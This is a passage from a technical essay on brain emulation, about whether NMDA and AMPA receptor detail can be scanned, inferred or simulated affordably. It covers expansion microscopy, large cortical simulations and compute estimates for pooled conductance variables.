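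Some of the variation in receptor number reflects real differences between synapses, which vary in receptor density as well as area. In *The Influence of Synaptic Size on AMPA Receptor Activation*, a simulation based on the shapes of real cortical synapses, the number of AMPA receptors depends on both. *Asynchronous release sites align with NMDA receptors in mouse hippocampal synapses* reports a median of 16 labeled AMPA receptors per synapse, with a range of 0 to 58, and a median of 10 labeled NMDA receptors, with a range of 0 to 55. *Selective disruption of synaptic NMDA receptors of the hippocampal trisynaptic circuit* describes the density of NMDA labels as "quite variable". Experience can also change density. *Fear Memory Retrieval Is Associated With a Reduction in AMPA Receptor Density* reports fewer AMPA receptors per unit of area at certain synapses in the amygdala, a change that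 measuring size alone could miss.

For recurrent processing, the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors matters most, and synapse size predicts it poorly because both receptors increase with size. Suppose that the count of each receptor varies by 50 percent around its average and that size explains 80 percent of the variance. That leaves an unexplained variation of about 22 percent for each receptor. If the two errors are independent, the ratio varies by roughly 32 percent among synapses of the same size. Random errors like these would largely cancel over the thousands of synapses on a neuron. But a modeler who inferred both receptor counts from size would also miss any consistent difference in the ratio between feedforward and feedback synapses, and that error would remain.

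Silent synapses have NMDA receptors but no working AMPA receptors, so they pass almost no current until something else depolarizes the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom note that they look the same as other synapses under electron microscopy. An emulation that inferred synaptic strength from size alone would give them ordinary weights, and they would wrongly excite resting cells. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in their roadmap that scanning might have to detect at least the AMPA receptors.

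Expansion microscopy could do this. It embeds the tissue in a gel that swells, so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that were too small before, and antibodies can still label particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues describe three recent versions:

- LICONN (2025) expands mouse cortex about 16-fold, enough to trace the neurons densely. Its labels mark the sending side of synapses and tell excitatory from inhibitory ones.
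- PRISM (2025) fills neurons with combinations of 18 proteins that serve as barcodes, which helps software to match up separated pieces of the same cell. It also maps molecules at synapses.
- multiExR (2024) shows more than 20 proteins in one piece of tissue, by staining and imaging it repeatedly.

The synaptic markers that Zanichelli and colleagues mention for LICONN are scaffold proteins, which hold a synapse together. None is a glutamate receptor, so they would not show the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors. But a method with room for 20 labels could include the four that matter most here, one for AMPA receptors and one each for the NR1, NR2A and NR2B subunits. The gold-particle studies labeled NR1 (now usually called GluN1), which all NMDA receptors contain, so even a perfect count of it would not distinguish the slower NR2B receptors from other NMDA receptors.

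Imaging speed is a serious obstacle. LICONN imaged about 0.001 cubic millimeters in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters, and each extra round of labels would add more time. Faster microscopes should help a great deal, since the microscope limits the speed rather than the tissue preparation. The LICONN researchers also trained a neural network to predict the locations of their markers from tissue structure alone. If that worked for receptors, a laboratory could stain a small sample and infer the rest. However, this can only work where synapses with different receptors also differ in structure, and silent synapses suggest that some don't.

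Cruder receptor maps already exist. A modeler could use Saito and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements in macaque V1 to check the receptor total in a simulated layer, but not to determine how those receptors are divided among pathways.

### What large simulations include

The Allen Institute in Seattle has built one of the most thorough models of V1, the area where much of the evidence for RPT comes from, although the model is of mouse V1. *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits* (Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions of the model, each with 230,000 neurons. One uses only point neurons. The other has about 52,000 neurons with detailed branches at the center, surrounded by simpler neurons. The researchers specified connection probabilities, synaptic weights, delays and where on the dendrite each type of connection ends. This list doesn't include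 separate AMPA and NMDA components or a rule for changing the weights.

*Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes a newer V1 model, with about 67,000 neurons and based on experimental data, that treats the time course of synapses more carefully. Each pair of cell types has its own kinetics, taken from curves fitted to currents recorded between pairs of neurons. Some of the curves have a fast and a slow part. The slow part can imitate the duration of an NMDA current, but a fixed curve can't reproduce its voltage dependence. And if the experimenters held the receiving cell near its resting voltage, as is usual when measuring excitatory currents, the fitted curve describes mainly the AMPA current.

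*Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation*, by Kuriyama and colleagues, describes the largest detailed simulation so far, which the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced together with the Allen Institute. The simulation has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes ion flows and voltages in the many compartments of each neuron, so the neurons are at level 5.

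A neuron model can have detailed branches but simplified receptors. If its synapses use a single fixed waveform, its dendrites will have no NMDA spikes, even if the model has hundreds of compartments. The simulated cortex was also in a resting state. A run of this kind shows that a computer can handle a model of this size, but it doesn't test how feedback changes the response to an image, and a second of activity is too short for lasting plasticity to matter.

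Models of the whole fruit fly brain are at the other extreme. The best known, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, uses the same simple equation for every neuron. It sets the weight of each connection from the number of synapses in the EM map, and uses the predicted transmitter to set whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory. It has no NMDA currents and no plasticity, yet it correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. This is impressive support for modeling synapses as plain weights, at least for reflex-like behavior in an insect. We can infer little from it about feedback in the human visual cortex, because most fast excitation in the fly's brain relies on acetylcholine.

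Large models can include NMDA currents. The Blue Brain Project's simulation of rat touch cortex has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and its excitatory synapses have both AMPA and NMDA conductances as well as short-term plasticity. However, it lacks a measured wiring diagram. Software placed model neurons in a volume, put synapses where their branches came close together and removed the excess. The fly model uses measured connections but has hardly any synaptic detail.

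### The cost of an NMDA variable

Suppose that a modeler gives every synapse one additional number, the fraction of its NMDA receptors that are active. The cost is roughly

number of synapses × variables per synapse × updates per second

A simulation typically updates every variable each 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. Adding one new variable per synapse to the Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex, which has 26 billion synapses, would therefore require 26 billion × 10,000 = 2.6 × 10¹⁴ extra updates for each second of simulated activity. At 4 bytes each, the new variables would occupy 104 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a single large graphics processor.

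Moving the data is harder than storing it. The processor must read and write each variable at every step, which comes to about 2 petabytes per second. A current high-end GPU moves about 8 terabytes per second, so it would run about 260 times slower than the brain even if it only moved data. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips, more than processing power, as the main bottlenecks for mammalian simulations.

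Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ synapses for a human brain. One NMDA variable for each would take up 4 of the 5.4 petabytes of fast memory in El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer. With two arithmetic operations per update, updating the variables would take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 11.5 times the 1.74 × 10¹⁸ that El Capitan has reached in a standard speed test. Some estimates put the number of synapses ten times lower, which would bring the required speed close to that test result.

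These figures assume an optimistic level of efficiency. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation of 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses, with three variables per synapse, that took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. In that time, the computer could have carried out about 6 million operations per synapse at its nominal speed, whereas the calculation above allows only 20,000 for an NMDA variable. Most of the load came from the synapses, but real programs also simulate the neurons, deliver spikes and wait for data.

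Most of the NMDA variables are unnecessary, because synapses on the same stretch of dendrite can share one if their conductances decay at the same rate. Suppose two such synapses have weights of 3 and 5 and a decay time constant of 100 milliseconds. The first is activated, the second follows 50 milliseconds later, and the modeler wants the total conductance after another 50 milliseconds. If the program tracks them separately, the first has fallen to 1.10 and the second to 3.03, a total of 4.14 after rounding. If it keeps one number for both, that number starts at 3, falls to 1.82, jumps by 5 to 6.82 and falls to 4.14.

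The answers agree because every conductance shrinks by the same proportion in the same time. In general, if G is the total NMDA conductance on a segment, the program needs only two rules:

- Between spikes, G decays with time constant τ.
- When a spike reaches synapse *i*, G increases by that synapse's weight, w_i.

All the synapses on a segment share one voltage, so the program can also calculate the magnesium block once for the whole segment and multiply it by G. *Impaired pre-synaptic plasticity and visual responses in auxilin-knockout mice* pools conductances this way in a small V1 network without NMDA receptors. Each neuron has one excitatory and one inhibitory conductance, and each arriving spike adds to one of them.

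| | One variable per synapse | Five segments per neuron, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex: variables | 26 billion | 45 million |
| Mouse cortex: memory | 104 gigabytes | 0.18 gigabytes |
| Human brain: variables | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Human brain: memory | 4 petabytes | 2 terabytes |
| Human brain: updates per second | 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

Even if each pooled update takes 20 operations because the magnesium block includes an exponential, the total for a human brain is 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 6 percent of El Capitan's speed in the same test. Five segments per neuron are too few to reproduce separate NMDA spikes on dozens of branches, but 100 would still require only a hundredth as many variables as there are synapses. The program must already deliver each spike to its synapses, so adding a weight to a second total takes little extra computation.

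Synapses on a segment can be pooled only if they share a time constant, so a segment with both NR2A and NR2B receptors needs two pools. With saturation, the effect of a spike depends on how many receptors at that synapse are already active, and that number depends only on when the sending neuron fired. If all of a neuron's synapses follow the same rule, the program can calculate the size of the jump once for the sender and scale it by each synapse's weight. Short-term depression can be handled the same way.

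The saving is smaller for the weights. If every synapse has its own ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors, the program must store a separate NMDA weight for each, which again requires the 4 petabytes for a human brain, although it reads each weight only when a spike arrives. The program needs to store only one ratio per pathway if the ratio is the same throughout that pathway.

Pooling fails for learning because calcium enters at a particular synapse and changes that synapse. A model in which NMDA channels control plasticity therefore has to keep at least one calcium variable for each synapse. Simpler rules avoid this by using the firing times of the two neurons, but they leave out the receptor's part in learning. An emulation can therefore include the electrical effects of NMDA receptors with fairly little computation, but including their chemical effects would take closer to the amount needed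 to model every synapse individually.

### Inferring what the scan leaves out

If a scan doesn't show the receptors, a modeler can estimate them from the cell type. EM shows a neuron's shape and connections, which often identify its type, and experiments on other brains provide typical values for synapses between two types. In the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (CNS*2018)* (2018), Lee, Mihalas and colleagues took this approach to short-term plasticity in mouse V1, grouping synapses by the classes of the sending and receiving neurons. Gene activity could refine the estimates, because it correlates strongly with some of a cell's electrical properties.

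Such estimates are averages, so they would give an emulation the receptors of a typical mouse or person and omit any changes that learning or illness had made to an individual's receptors. They may also be least reliable for feedback. Researchers usually measure synapses between two neurons in the same slice, but a feedback axon starts in another area, and cutting the slice separates it from its cell body. A table based on neighboring cells would assign feedback synapses the values of local ones unless someone measured the long-range pathways separately, by activating their fibers with light.

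Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, where researchers can measure both in the same individual, and then applying the result to mammals. The choice of animal matters for NMDA receptors, because a rule learned from fruit flies would be a poor guide to glutamate synapses in the human cortex. Larval zebrafish seem more promising because they are vertebrates, though they have no layered cortex.

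The other option is to adjust the receptor parameters until the model reproduces recorded activity. Modern software can do this by gradient descent, the method that trains artificial neural networks, but the recordings are a weak point. Calcium imaging can cover up to a million neurons in mouse cortex, but it often takes only one to 30 images per second, too few to follow an AMPA current that lasts a few milliseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that whole-brain recordings of single cells will probably never be available for humans.

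Even perfect recordings might not identify the receptors, because different parameters can produce the same activity. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 study by Achard and De Schutter in which quite different sets of ion-channel conductances gave a model neuron the same behavior. The sets that worked lay in narrow, separate regions, so a modeler could not rely on the average of two of them.

For example, suppose one model uses AMPA receptors for feedback synapses and another uses NMDA receptors, and a modeler adjusts both to deliver the same average current to cells at −60 millivolts. The two models may be almost indistinguishable in a quiet brain. When an image depolarizes the cells to −40 millivolts, the AMPA current falls by a third and the NMDA current nearly doubles. Feedback is then almost three times as strong in the NMDA model as in the AMPA model, just when recurrent processing is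 supposed to begin.

The Allen Institute's V1 model had a related problem. The researchers had adjusted its connections until its firing rates resembled those in living mice. But when Rimehaug and colleagues compared the model with recordings of where current flows into and out of cells across the layers of the cortex, the two didn't match. The match improved after they changed some of the weights and added feedback from higher areas, which the original model lacked. A V1 model can evidently produce realistic firing rates without that feedback.

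More recordings of undisturbed activity would not necessarily prevent such mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off. Drugs are the obvious way to disturb receptors. A modeler could fit a V1 model to normal responses only, then reduce its AMPA or NMDA currents and see whether it predicts the effects of CNQX and APV in monkeys. A model with AMPA feedback and one with NMDA feedback might fit the normal responses equally well, but they should respond differently to simulated APV. This test would work for a general model of monkey V1, but not for a model of one particular brain that has already been preserved and sliced, because the drugs can no longer be tried on that brain.
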